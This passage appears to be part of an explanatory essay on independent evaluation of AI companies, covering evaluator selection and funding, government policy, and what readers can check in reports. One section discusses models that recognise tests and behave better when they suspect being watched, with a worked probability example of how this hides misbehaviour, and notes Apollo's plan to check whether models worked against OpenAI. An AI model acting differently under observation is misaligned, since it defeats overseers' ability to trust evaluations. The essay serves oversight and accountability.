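Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators in all of their agreements, and OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult because few organisations have the necessary skills, but a government or an industry body could still draw names from a short list.

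There is no central pool of money to pay evaluators either. METR and Transluce come closest, since they don't take fees from the companies in these assessments, but an evaluator without outside donors couldn't afford to do the same. A pool would also need someone other than the companies to decide which evaluator gets the next contract.

METR checks Anthropic's work by reviewing its risk reports, but nobody routinely repeats a random sample of the evaluators' own work. Anthropic hopes eventually to give several evaluators employee-like access and have each publish its own analysis. Readers could then compare the analyses, but agreement between them would mean less if the evaluators all relied on the same records selected by Anthropic, just as Goldman argued that agreement means less among experts who copy each other.

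An AI evaluator is also much harder to check than a pollution auditor. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could reasonably disagree, and paying for accuracy would be difficult when nobody knows the correct answer. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also stresses repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Publishing the evidence would help other researchers find mistakes, but companies' redactions limit this.

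### Government policy

In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its own commitments under the accord. But Akinai notes that the industry has no common standard yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. A company could therefore keep its pledge with a demanding evaluator or an undemanding one, so users learn very little from the fact that it has an evaluator.

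Britain has treated outside assurance partly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market for checking AI systems. It values the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of this market. The roadmap, published by a government that has since left office, proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems. These might eventually let users look up an evaluator's credentials, as they can an accountant's.

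The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* surveys American plans. The Center, a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but says it is very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, describes proposals to require audits of particular uses of AI, to have private organisations certify models, or to have a government body approve models before release.

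The Center warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A job applicant who heard that an employer's software had passed an audit might feel reassured without being treated any better. The risk is greatest when the public is told that an audit took place but not what it covered.

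### Models that suspect a test

Even an honest evaluator with full access may see a model behaving better than usual, because the model may recognise the test. Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI that models' awareness of being tested or watched affects how they behave.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a badly behaved model suspects a test in 96% of cases and acts well in all of them. It could reveal itself only in the other 4%. If the cases were independent and it misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test, 30 cases would expose it about 71% of the time, while a single case would expose it only 4% of the time. If it recognised every test, it would never be caught, and its good behaviour in tests would be no evidence at all.

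Access to internal records can help with this problem. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have worked against the company during ordinary internal use, and METR will study records of a training run. A model doing routine work may have less reason to suspect a test, though it may still suspect one. A report would therefore be most useful to a user if it included evidence from real use as well as from tests, and stated how often the model seemed to suspect a test.

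### The version tested and the version used

An evaluator may also test a different product from the one on the user's phone. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

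Transluce's report will describe models closer to those people use, because it can cover only released ones. But Transluce will test them through privileged access at OpenAI's offices, and a model can behave differently in the consumer app. Klem and Peters found large differences in sycophancy between apps and developer interfaces. If evaluators published separate figures for the app, readers could see how much the results differ.

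For some questions, users can avoid the problem by verifying the answer themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot about a polling place or a registration deadline can check the answer on the local election office's website, whichever version of the chatbot gave it.

### What a reader can check in a report

A user doesn't need technical training to find out who paid for an evaluation. A good report also lists benefits other than fees, such as free computing or the prospect of future work. If the report doesn't mention funding, the evaluator's website may have a policy on it. Financial independence from the company means more if the evaluator could also withstand losing the company's cooperation.

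The right to publish matters because a company that can block reports can make its record look better than it is. If evaluators write 100 reports, half of them unfavourable, and companies block 40 of the unfavourable ones, the public will see 60 reports, 83% of them favourable. In an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, companies could withdraw or require redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says near the top that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader can check for such a statement in a minute or two, but has to trust the evaluator's word that it is true.

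The report should also name the version tested and give the dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but concerns models from 15 July. A user can compare those details with the version listed in the app's settings, if the app lists one. The subject of the test matters just as much. METR's review examines whether AI systems that speed up AI research could lead to a catastrophe. Even a perfect result would give the man with the blood-pressure tablet no evidence that Claude knows which painkillers he can take.

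Unfavourable findings suggest that an evaluator is independent. In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to publicise that view. Readers can check whether a criticism affects one of the company's main claims, since an evaluator could include a few harmless criticisms to look independent. They can also look at the evaluator's earlier reports. If none disagreed with a company about anything important, another favourable report should raise a reader's confidence very little.
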